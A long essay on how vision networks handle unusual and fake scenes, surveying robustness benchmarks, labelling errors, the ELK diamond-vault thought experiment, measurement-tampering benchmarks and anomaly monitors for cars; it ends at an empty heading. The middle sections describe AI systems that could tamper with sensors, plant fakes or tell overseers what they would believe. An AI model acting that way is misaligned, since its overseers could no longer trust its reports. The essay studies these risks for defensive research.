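ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, both from 2019, are collections of photographs that networks of the time performed very poorly on. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had workers photograph objects with the room, rotation and camera angle assigned at random. They then tested six ImageNet-trained networks on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. It varied by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for background and camera angle. Keeping only the easiest conditions restored most of the lost accuracy.

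*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) disputes how much of the drop comes from those three factors. The networks had trained on ImageNet, whose images mostly show individual objects, but Barbu and colleagues tested them on whole scenes, so clutter may explain some of the drop.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading photographs from public websites, discarding those that ResNet-50 got right or nearly right, and choosing 7,500 clear ones from the rest. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2% of them right, while people got about 90%. Because the researchers deliberately kept the hard photographs, the 2% does not show how often networks fail on ordinary ones. A better guide is their count for dragonflies, where ResNet-50 failed badly on 8,925 of 81,413 photographs, or about 11%, though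 some of the 8,925 were presumably blurred or mislabelled.

Scores are now much higher. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet for ViT-22B, a 2023 network, and higher scores on both for two newer networks, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.8% on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet for an intermediate version of its network, and 87.1% after further training on videos with their titles and descriptions. Testing procedures differ, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the 29% from 2019, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by those differences.

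More training data contributed to the improvement. Bolya and colleagues used 2.3 billion images with captions, nearly 2,000 times as many images as ImageNet has. The type of data may matter as well as the amount. CLIP, an earlier network trained on captioned images, holds up better on unusual photographs than other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, according to the Georgia Tech lecture *L4 CLIP to SigLIP2*. Adding more labelled images, the older kind of data, had helped less. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using ten times as many raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 10%.

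Training methods and network size also played a part. Bolya and colleagues kept the images and the computing budget fixed and changed only how they trained the network. Five of their changes together raised its ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and its average across six tests, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, by 5.0 points. Another change, cropping the training images at random, varying their brightness and colour, and flipping some of them, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Larger networks also did better, particularly with the new methods. These experiments don't show how much of the total improvement since 2019 came from each cause.

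Some of the gain could also come from test photographs that were in the training data. This is a particular concern with ImageNet-A, because its photographs came from sites such as Flickr, which large web collections may also draw on. Barbu and colleagues took new photographs and put a thin red border around each one so that anyone could search a training set for copies. But their pictures have been online for years, and it is unclear how much overlap adds to either score.

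Models that score well on these two tests may still have trouble with unfamiliar images. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and folding tasks, each in a standard version and a version designed to differ from it. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions and 80.6% on the others, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Neither model had special training on the puzzles, so the second set may simply be harder, and puzzles are very different from photographs of roads or soldiers.

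### Collecting the odd cases

In the cow example, adding 400 unusual photographs was enough to make the shape rule better than the grass rule. Such photographs can be cheap. The workers who took pictures for Barbu and colleagues spent about a minute and a half on each one and earned about 10 dollars an hour. That comes to roughly 24,000 dollars for all 95,824 pictures, or 48 cents for each of the 50,000 that were usable. But the researchers excluded people, plants, and objects that were dangerous or hard to move, so the collection contains no soldiers or trees.

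Simulation avoids that restriction. A developer can put a 3D model of a soldier in any pose and know the correct label without anyone having to label the image. *Elephants and Algorithms* (2023), a review of wildlife monitoring, reports promising results from adding simulated images to the training data. Making the images realistic enough is difficult. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the best 30. Barbu and colleagues also warn that modern detectors perform much better on simulated images than on real ones, so a good score in simulation may not carry over to real images.

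For camera traps, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes a way to reduce the number of new photographs needed. A general detector first finds the animal, and a second network, trained on a smaller set of labelled images, identifies the species. *Elephants and Algorithms* says that one such detector, MegaDetector, adapts easily to new places.

The main objection is that rare scenes are too varied to collect. With 80 kinds of object there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible groups of three, without counting changes in pose or lighting. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require even every pair in the training set. New examples can also create new shortcuts. If the 400 extra photographs all show cows on beaches, a network can learn that either grass or sand means "cow", and it will still miss a cow in the street.

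Some early experiments support the objection. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of their 30 objects in odd poses to the training data, but the network still did poorly on other objects of the same kinds. Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class and reached only 50% accuracy. But they adjusted only the network's last layer, so it could recombine the features it already had but not learn new ones.

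The reply is that a network can handle cases it hasn't seen if it learns features that work in general. For example, the network trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures coped better with every kind of image distortion tested except blur, although it had not trained on any of them. Perception Encoder's ObjectNet scores are stronger evidence, since Bolya and colleagues didn't train it on labelled ObjectNet examples. For common objects in odd places and positions, the reply now looks largely right. Its limits are harder to judge. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large collections contain shortcuts. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) introduced a set of deliberately unusual photographs and found that networks did far worse on them than on ImageNet.

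The reply is weaker for staged scenes, because a feature that identifies trees in general may also identify pictures of trees. About 23% of the photographs that workers sent in for ObjectNet showed an object on a screen instead of the object itself. Barbu and colleagues removed them, partly because networks recognised them very easily. Naming the object on the screen normally counts as correct, so a network can get better at recognising trees without learning to reject a cardboard one. To teach it the difference, developers would need pictures of fakes labelled as fakes.

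## The case that human labels are at fault

Pictures of fakes help train a vision system to spot them only if the people who label the pictures know that they show fakes. As long as labellers take only a quick look at each photograph, neither a better camera nor more photographs will solve the problem. Faulty labels can explain why good fakes fool machine vision, but not why the somersaulting Marines did, since any labeller would have recognised them as people.

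### What people call a tree

Leo Gao's *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* starts from the idea that a person who sorts objects into trees and other things is following a procedure, even if nobody could write it down. The person wants to know whether an object actually is a tree, and the procedure turns what they see into a verdict. That verdict is wrong when the person doesn't know enough biology to detect a fake.

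To predict people's verdicts, a model needs to reproduce the procedure they use to reach them, including its mistakes. Gao doubts that "actually a tree" can be defined as the verdict people would reach after unlimited study, because the study might never settle on an answer or might settle on a wrong one. Even if that definition works, it is a worse guide to what people will say today than the procedure they actually use.

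Asking the model what is "really" there does not solve the problem either. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates a scene molecule by molecule. The person understands the question "is there actually a tree?" but still has to find the tree among the molecules.

A commenter on the essay objected that this might be true only of models that learn from text. The commenter argued that if a person rewards a model for cutting down trees, the model has to learn which objects the word "tree" refers to. The reply was that the reward still depends on a person's judgment, and the model could fool that person by cutting down the tree and putting up a papier-mâché one in its place.

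The reply is right about feedback from a distance, but someone who leans on the papier-mâché tree will discover that it is fake and can correct the label. How many labels stay wrong therefore depends heavily on how often people check.

### An infrared channel with colour labels

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how this affects the remedy of adding sensors. A network receives colour pictures plus an infrared channel, in a band where living leaves and dry cardboard always give different readings. The labellers see only the colour pictures, in which a cardboard tree looks exactly like a real one. The training set has 4,900 pictures of real trees, 5,000 of scenes with nothing tree-like in them, and possibly 100 of cardboard trees.

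The network could learn a colour rule, which labels something a "tree" whenever its colours and shapes look right, or a combined rule, which also requires the infrared reading of living leaves. The table shows how many of each rule's answers would count as wrong in training.

| Training set | Colour rule | Combined rule | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 0 of 9,900 | 0 of 9,900 | Neither |
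| 100 fakes with the label "tree" | 0 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | Colour rule |
| 100 fakes with correct labels after inspection | 100 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 | Combined rule |

Without fakes, both rules fit the labels equally well, so which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which pattern is easier to learn. A few images of bare oaks would favour the colour rule, because labellers call them trees even though they have no leaves.

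When people label the fakes "tree", using the infrared channel raises the network's training error, because training treats each correct rejection of a cardboard tree as a mistake. Testing would not expose the problem if the same people labelled the test images, since the colour rule would score 100% and the combined rule 99%.

In practice, people might inspect some of the fakes and miss the rest. Suppose they correct the labels of a share $q$. If the network gives every fake a probability $p$ of being a tree, its average loss on the fakes, by the cross-entropy formula that classifiers usually train on, is

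$$-(1-q)\log p - q\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-q$. If people inspect 30% of the fakes, the network does best by giving each cardboard tree a probability of 0.7. That still counts as "tree" at a threshold of 0.5, but it is lower than the score for a real tree, and a developer might notice. A network with only the colour channels can't separate the fakes from the real trees. Of the 5,000 pictures that look like trees, 4,970 have the label "tree", so it does best by giving all of them 0.994.

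The extra sensor is therefore useful in training only if the labels are correct, but labellers need that sensor to identify perfect colour fakes. Developers can easily get correct labels by building the fakes themselves, since they then know which objects are fake. Vetrekar and colleagues' face-recognition tests had reliable labels for the same reason. Engineers can also bypass labels with a fixed rule, such as a minimum vegetation index, though this will reject the bare oaks.

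### The diamond in the vault

Correct labels are harder to get if nobody can recognise the fake, even on inspection. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this with a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does that.

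The system includes a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from its footage so far and a possible plan of action. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted video would look good to people. A plan that stops the thief produces such a video, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. Later discussions often use the example of a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. This is a staged scene, much like a wall painted as open road.

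To predict the picture correctly after tampering, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The desired reporter is a "direct translator". If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault. The feared alternative is a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in simple situations that people fully understand. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

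One remedy is for a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others notices nothing, so the operator's label is correct where the observer's would have been wrong. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by simulating an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

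That objection is weak for cardboard trees, because people make them and somebody knows where they are. It matters much more if an AI system produces the fake. ARC also rejects a method if it can describe one plausible case where the method fails, however unlikely. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for new methods and paid out $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

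### A sensor the system doesn't know about

Another proposal is to install a second sensor and keep it out of the system's model of the vault. A system that plans only to make the known camera's picture look good has no reason to fool the hidden sensor. If the camera and the hidden sensor give conflicting readings, the developers know something is wrong.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that a capable system may discover the hidden sensor, perhaps by noticing it or by inferring it from what the developers did in the past. A human simulator could then predict every sensor's readings and report what a person would conclude from them. In a variant, the model predicts the readings of sensors that nobody has built, but it is trained only on real sensors, so its answers about imaginary ones may be meaningless. If only its predictions about real sensors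 are reliable, the method again depends on installing many sensors and hoping that tampering with all of them is hard. In the most extreme counterexample, tiny machines replace everything in the room and imitate the result of any test, including the sound and the yolk when somebody cracks an egg.

A fake can also fool a hidden sensor by accident. A screen some distance in front of two neighbouring cameras blocks both, and a counterfeit diamond looks real on any number of cameras. A hidden scale under the pedestal would be more useful than a hidden camera, because a plan that produces a good picture may not produce the right weight. A thief who wants to fool the owner has a reason to match the weight too only if he knows about the scale.

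The hidden sensor also becomes less informative if developers keep redesigning the system until it passes. Suppose 60% of possible designs fool only the known camera, 10% fool both sensors and 30% protect the diamond. A design that passes has a 30 in 40 chance, or 75%, of protecting the diamond. That chance stays the same if the developers discard each failed design and draw another at random, but it falls if they use each failure to adjust the design, because the adjustments may make the tampering harder to detect.

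Wartime infrared film worked much like a hidden sensor until there were paints and plastics that matched living plants in infrared. ARC is right that such a sensor gives no guarantee, but it can still be useful as long as the people making the fakes don't know about it or can't fool it.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault example into an experiment with language models. They built four collections of text in which several measurements indicate whether something good has happened. In some cases, which they call fake positives, every measurement is positive although the good thing hasn't happened. The goal is to tell fake positives from real ones without any examples labeled "fake".

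In the diamond collection, each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes a diamond. In a fake positive, the program might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and alter the functions that report the shine and the description. The other collections contain stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor, passages that a language model edited under complicated instructions, and programs that may be wrong but pass their tests. For example, a program that should add two numbers passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 if it doubles the first number.

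Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its activations, the internal values it computes. Their main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table uses the same kind of score to show how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

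| Collection | Training examples | Fake positives | Prediction score | Detection methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% | 0.93 | Four beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 3,825 | 13% | 0.91 | Three beat the simple baselines |
| Edited text | 5,313 | 2% | 0.75 | Two beat the simple baselines |
| Programs with tests | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.80 | None beat the simple baselines |

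One of the better methods relies on failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. For trees, this would mean learning the signs of a fake from poor fakes, which pass in colour but fail in infrared, then looking for those signs in fakes that pass both tests. A related idea, from Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to ask why several cameras agree. Normally they agree because the same diamond is in front of them all, but after tampering they agree for some other reason.

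It is unclear how well the methods worked. Roger and colleagues compared them with a probe trained on the true labels. In their results section, they report that no method came close to that probe on the diamonds or the stories, but in their discussion they describe some methods as almost matching it on both. The safest conclusion is that a model's activations can contain usable evidence of tampering, at least in simple cases. The methods did worst on two collections, possibly because neither has examples where failed tampering leaves strong evidence. The experiment also included no attempts to evade detection, and the models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion weights.

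A later theoretical result helps explain why researchers look inside the model at all. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The core of the argument is short. Let $h$ be an honest system and $s$ a system that gives whatever answers its evaluators would judge true. If

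$$h(x) = s(x) \quad \text{for every training scene } x,$$

then both get the same feedback, and training has no basis for choosing between them. They can still differ on a later scene that would fool the evaluators.

One of their examples closely resembles the infrared case. A drone has a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its operator receives both streams but can't interpret the lidar data, so the drone may have much better information about an object's shape than the person judging its answers. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's activations, such as the one Roger and colleagues used.

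Two further studies from 2026 found a gap between a language model's internal state and its answers, although neither involved sensors. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, researchers altered the activations of eight models and asked the models about it. In the main test, none could tell a real alteration from a sham one. Yet a probe on the same activations detected the alteration well above chance in both models where the researchers had calibrated its strength. A model fine-tuned to report alterations did so almost perfectly, even for kinds it had not been trained on. This fits the idea that correct labels can teach a model to report information it already has.

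*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Researchers changed words in models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text that followed, but almost none reported tampering. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. A strange word tends to make the next words harder to predict anyway, so the lower probabilities don't show that the models had identified the tampering.

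### Is "real tree" a natural category?

The labels would matter less if capable networks learned the difference between real and fake trees anyway. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a general reason to expect this. He uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of some part of the world that keeps the information relevant to things far away from it. Knowing that something is a tree helps us predict, without tracking each cell, that it will have roots, drop leaves and burn. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind or machine arrive at roughly the same ones.

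Real trees seem a good candidate for a natural category, since a cardboard tree has no roots and won't grow. Wentworth has pointed to image-generating networks in which a small, local change adds or removes trees, although nobody had taught the networks that category. But those networks only have to produce convincing pictures, and a cardboard tree can look as convincing as a real one. This evidence therefore supports "things that look like trees" as a natural category more than "real trees".

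*There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* explains that trees evolved separately many times, so they aren't a single branch of the plant family tree. Common descent is therefore a poor way to define a tree, but living trees still share a structure that cardboard lacks.

A more serious objection is that a system's categories depend on its sensors and its task. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first would be likely to form the category "blue". The essay also describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. A player who scores points for making the top half black needs the category "top half", while a player who scores for the middle needs "middle". By the same reasoning, a detector scored on how well it matches labellers' verdicts does not need the category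 "real tree".

A reply to that essay accepts that different sensors slow the process, but points out that people developed the concept of infrared without being able to see it. On this view, systems converge on the same categories once they are capable enough and pursue a wide range of goals. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a robot that has to climb, prune and saw trees than for a camera that only labels them.

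Learning the category is also not enough if the network doesn't use it in its answers. Gao thinks "actually a tree" might be a useful concept for advanced models, and much of his remaining optimism comes from that possibility. But he also expects models' concepts to move further from human ones as the models become more capable. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the worse possibility that a good predictor might not represent the difference between a real scene and tampered sensors at all, in which case no reporter could extract it.

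An experiment with trees could provide evidence either way. Researchers could train a network on colour and infrared pictures of trees, using labels from people who see only the colour version. They could then use a few hundred inspected cardboard trees to train a probe on the network's activations, and test the probe on plastic trees, painted trees and trees on screens. If the probe recognised all of these as fakes, that would suggest the network had learned something close to "real tree" despite its labels. If the probe needed new examples for each material, that would count against the hypothesis. Some of the fakes would have to match real leaves in infrared but differ in another way, such as how they move in the wind. Otherwise, the probe could succeed from the infrared channel alone.

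## The case for systems that recognise unfamiliar scenes and stop

Infrared cameras, extra photographs and corrected labels help against fakes that somebody has thought of, but safety engineers usually assume that some scenes will surprise them anyway. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) argue in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* that robots can meet endlessly many situations, so developers can never rule out rare failures, and that waiting for a failure before fixing it is unacceptable in something like a car. On this view, a system needs a way to detect unfamiliar scenes and a safe response, such as slowing down, stopping or calling a person.

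### Known and unknown hazards

Carmakers have a formal framework for this in ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. In the standard's terms, whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the "triggering condition", and the poor recognition is the "performance insufficiency".

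Engineers who use the standard need to sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know about the scenario and whether the car's behaviour in it is hazardous. A 2021 draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, calls the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. The table sorts some scenarios with cardboard trees into the four areas.

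| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | In tests, the car labels a cutout on the verge "tree" and drives past |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | In tests, the car brakes sharply for a flimsy cutout in a motorway lane |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A lorry carries a cutout upright, and the car behind brakes for a tree in the road |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A cutout stands in a shop window and has no effect on the car |

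A scenario's area depends on what the car does, not on whether it labels the object correctly. A car that labels the cutout on the verge "tree" is wrong but safe. Engineers move scenarios out of Area 3 by discovering them, and out of Area 2 by changing the system, but they can never be sure that Area 3 is empty. ASAM, an association that develops automotive standards, describes the aim in its *Automotive Industry Insights* as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown unsafe ones.

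That chance is hard to establish by driving. ISO gives, as one example of a test target, an endurance run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour. If hazardous events occur independently at a rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of $N$ hours without one is $e^{-rN}$, which falls to 5% when $rN$ is about 3. A run of 30,000 hours without a hazardous event is therefore evidence that the rate is below about one event in 10,000 hours, and dangerous staged scenes may well be rarer than that.

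Developers can also restrict a system to the conditions they designed it for, such as certain road types, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. If the domain is dry motorways, a car can use a map and a rain sensor to detect that it is about to leave it. But "no cardboard trees" would be useless as a condition, since the car would have to recognise a cutout to detect that it had left the domain.

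The level of automation determines whether a person or the system is responsible for the safe response. At Level 2, the driver watches the road at all times and takes over when necessary. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. At Levels 3 and 4, the response usually begins only after something has detected a problem, so it offers little protection against a fake that goes unnoticed.

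The standard does not clearly cover deliberate fakes. It excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO's definition of misuse leaves out any use of the system that is meant to cause harm. The standard does cover a cutout that a theatre company drops on the road, because the cutout becomes part of the car's surroundings, but it is less clear whether it covers the same cutout put there to cause a crash.

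### Confidence scores and the Air Force test

The simplest check uses the confidence scores that a detector already produces. If the highest score for an object is below a threshold, the system treats the object as unfamiliar. This adds little computation, but it fails when the scores stay high on unfamiliar images.

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program greatly overestimated its accuracy when its input changed. Major General Daniel Simpson described the experiment to the news site Defense One in 2021 (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first worked with a sensor that had an oblique view and was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a sensor that was searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, while its own estimate was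 90%. He blamed the training data.

If every answer had a confidence near 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have let them all through, although about three in four were wrong. The confidence of each answer is an assumption, because the only evidence is Simpson's round numbers. The Defense One article doesn't give the number of images, define a correct answer or explain how the program arrived at 90%. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with a different sensor and viewing angle.

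A much simpler check might have prevented the failure. A sensor's operators normally know its type and where it points. If the developers had specified the oblique angle in the program's operational design domain, a fixed rule could have rejected the overhead images.

### Distance and disagreement

Another check ignores the network's answer and measures how far the image is from familiar ones. On the way to its answer, a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and images with similar content tend to have similar features. Developers store the features of many scenes that the system handles well, $\phi(x_1), \dots, \phi(x_n)$, and score each new image by its distance from the nearest one:

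$$s(x) = \min_i \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|.$$

The system raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

There are many variants. Elhafsi and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from clusters of familiar images and gives more weight to differences in features that usually vary little. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues split each image into 256 patches and compared them with stored patches, so the system could also show where the unfamiliar part was.

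Developers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. For an ordinary tree, five networks might give confidences of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97. For an object unlike anything in training, they might give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, because nothing in training made them agree about it. However, networks trained on the same photographs and labels may all mistake a cardboard tree for a real one. Comparing a camera with lidar gives more independent evidence, unless both fail on the same scene.

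### Missed anomalies and false alarms

All these checks need a threshold, and a stricter one reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 images, ten of them unfamiliar.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unfamiliar images caught | Unfamiliar images missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
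|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 500 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.3% |
| 2.33 | 100 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6% |
| 3.09 | 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 12% |

Elhafsi and colleagues ran their monitor on two images a second. At that rate, 10,000 images cover less than an hour and a half of driving, and a car that stopped 500 times in that period would be unusable. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but the delay may be too long when a hazard appears suddenly.

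The false-alarm rate may also rise in new places. Elhafsi and colleagues set their thresholds so that 5% of images from ordinary simulated drives triggered an alarm. On other drives, the Mahalanobis distance triggered false alarms on 37% of the images without an anomaly. Ronecker and colleagues found that many of their system's false alarms came from patches of vegetation and unusual buildings, which were new to the system but harmless.

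Stopping can itself be dangerous. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations, traffic lights being transported and pictures of stop signs made the car stop in the middle of intersections or on a freeway. A false alarm could do the same if the car's only response is to brake. Anyone could also use a strange object to deliberately stop a car that brakes for anything unfamiliar.

### Why a good fake passes as familiar

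Suppose $x_r$ is an image of a real tree, $x_f$ is an image of a cutout, and $\phi$ gives the features that the network computes from an image. If $\phi(x_f) = \phi(x_r)$, every score the system computes from those features is the same for both images, so the cutout and the tree are equally familiar to it. Identical readings always get identical answers, but here the pixels can differ, as long as the network discards the difference when it computes the features.

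The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. For the distance score above,

$$|s(x_f) - s(x_r)| \le \|\phi(x_f) - \phi(x_r)\|.$$

If the threshold is 5, the real tree scores 2, and the cutout's features are within 1 of the tree's, then the cutout scores at most 3 and passes.

Training encourages a network to classify a printed cutout of a tree as a tree. To recognise trees in any season and from any angle, the network has to ignore many details that don't affect the label, and the sheen of printed board may be one of them. Cutouts labelled "tree" in the training set would strengthen this effect.

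Developers could instead compute the score from an earlier stage of the network, which retains more fine detail. But ordinary scenes also vary a lot in fine detail, so this would probably cause more false alarms.

### Familiar parts in odd combinations

Other scenes confuse a system because familiar objects appear in an odd combination. Elhafsi and colleagues call these semantic anomalies. In their main examples, Tesla cars reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines such a scene as one with two objects whose relationship is not in the set of expected relationships. Traffic lights and trucks are both ordinary, but a truck seldom carries a traffic light. A cardboard tree beside a road has no such odd relationship if it looks like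 a real tree.

Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model, text-davinci-003, to find these combinations. In a driving simulator, an object detector turned each image into a list of phrases such as "a car on the road". The language model then assessed whether each object was common, whether it could influence the car or cause an unsafe manoeuvre, and whether the car could drive safely near it. It caught 92% of 50 anomalies, which included odd combinations and strange objects such as elephants. The Mahalanobis distance caught 48%, and SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty, caught 30%. The language model raised false alarms on 22% of the images with no anomaly in view.

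The scoring was generous because the researchers counted a single alarm while the anomaly was in view as a success, but counted false alarms image by image. On the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But chance can't explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis distance was scored the same way and had more false alarms on those drives, yet caught far fewer anomalies.

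Most of the language model's errors came from the object detector, which once described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The method therefore relies on the detector to distinguish a picture from an object. If the detector describes a cutout as a tree by the road, the description contains nothing unusual for the language model to flag. The language model's judgments could also be arbitrary. In two cases where it was wrong, changing the order of the objects in the description reversed its answer.

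The language model was also poor at detecting the object detector's mistakes. On ordinary drives, it flagged 9% of them, while SCOD flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. The two methods are therefore more useful together than alone.

An odd scene doesn't always make the system fail. In another of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while a misleading object lay on the table, such as a purple-headed spatula near purple blocks. The language model flagged 216 of 250 such scenes. The arm failed in 52% of the flagged scenes and 68% of the other 34, so the flags didn't help predict failure.

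Later studies mostly use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Ronecker and colleagues tested GPT-4o on simulated scenes from the same line of work, alongside a distance score for whole objects. Brusnicki and colleagues had a model describe the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment before it judged a photograph. They then trained a smaller model on its verdicts, some of which people had corrected. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a model that would run beside the driving software and trigger a safe handover.

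Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judged the car's action as well as the scene. Their model took a video that ended before the outcome, predicted what a careful driver should do, and compared that with what the car did.

| Study | Test material | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronecker and colleagues, GPT-4o | Simulated images | 33% | 3% |
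| Ronecker and colleagues, distance score for objects | Simulated images | 44% | 17% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, smaller model | 1,020 real photographs | 91% | About 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Clips from a driving-theory test | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 computer-generated videos | 77% | 12% |

Ronecker and colleagues scored every image separately, so one alarm per anomaly was not enough, which makes GPT-4o's 33% hard to compare with the 92% from 2023. GPT-4o detected 62% of the strange objects but only 12% of the stop signs on billboards. The distance scores responded mainly to things that looked new. In one case, the version that compared patches flagged an unfamiliar model of truck but not the traffic lights on it.

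Brusnicki and colleagues' result is the most impressive, and it comes from real photographs. However, half of their test photographs contained anomalies. If only one in 1,000 did, a model with the same error rates would raise about 35 false alarms for every correct one. Another model generated the initial labels and two people reviewed them, so the labels may over-represent the kinds of oddity that such models detect.

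Runwal and colleagues missed their target of catching 90% of hazards. They report meeting a second target, that at least 80% of alarms should be correct, but they measured this on still photographs, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On video, only 38% of alarms were correct. When they compressed the model further, it caught 11% of hazards, yet its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because most of the clips were normal. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

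Stopping is often the wrong response to an odd scene, and Adejumo and colleagues' approach takes this into account. A car should stop for a fire hose across the road but not for a picture of a stop sign. In a variant of their main test, the system caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half of the 42 errors in that variant came from a single group of scenes with a mural, which is a worrying sign for how the system would handle painted walls. The typical judgment took 47 seconds, so the system could review a drive afterwards but not stop a car in time.

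*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes saving time by using two stages. A fast check compares each observation with the robot's earlier experience. A slower language model then examines only the observations that the check flags, determines whether they are dangerous and chooses a response. A convincing cardboard tree would probably never reach the language model, because the fast check would pass it as familiar.

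## Can ordinary cameras tell a picture from the thing pictured?

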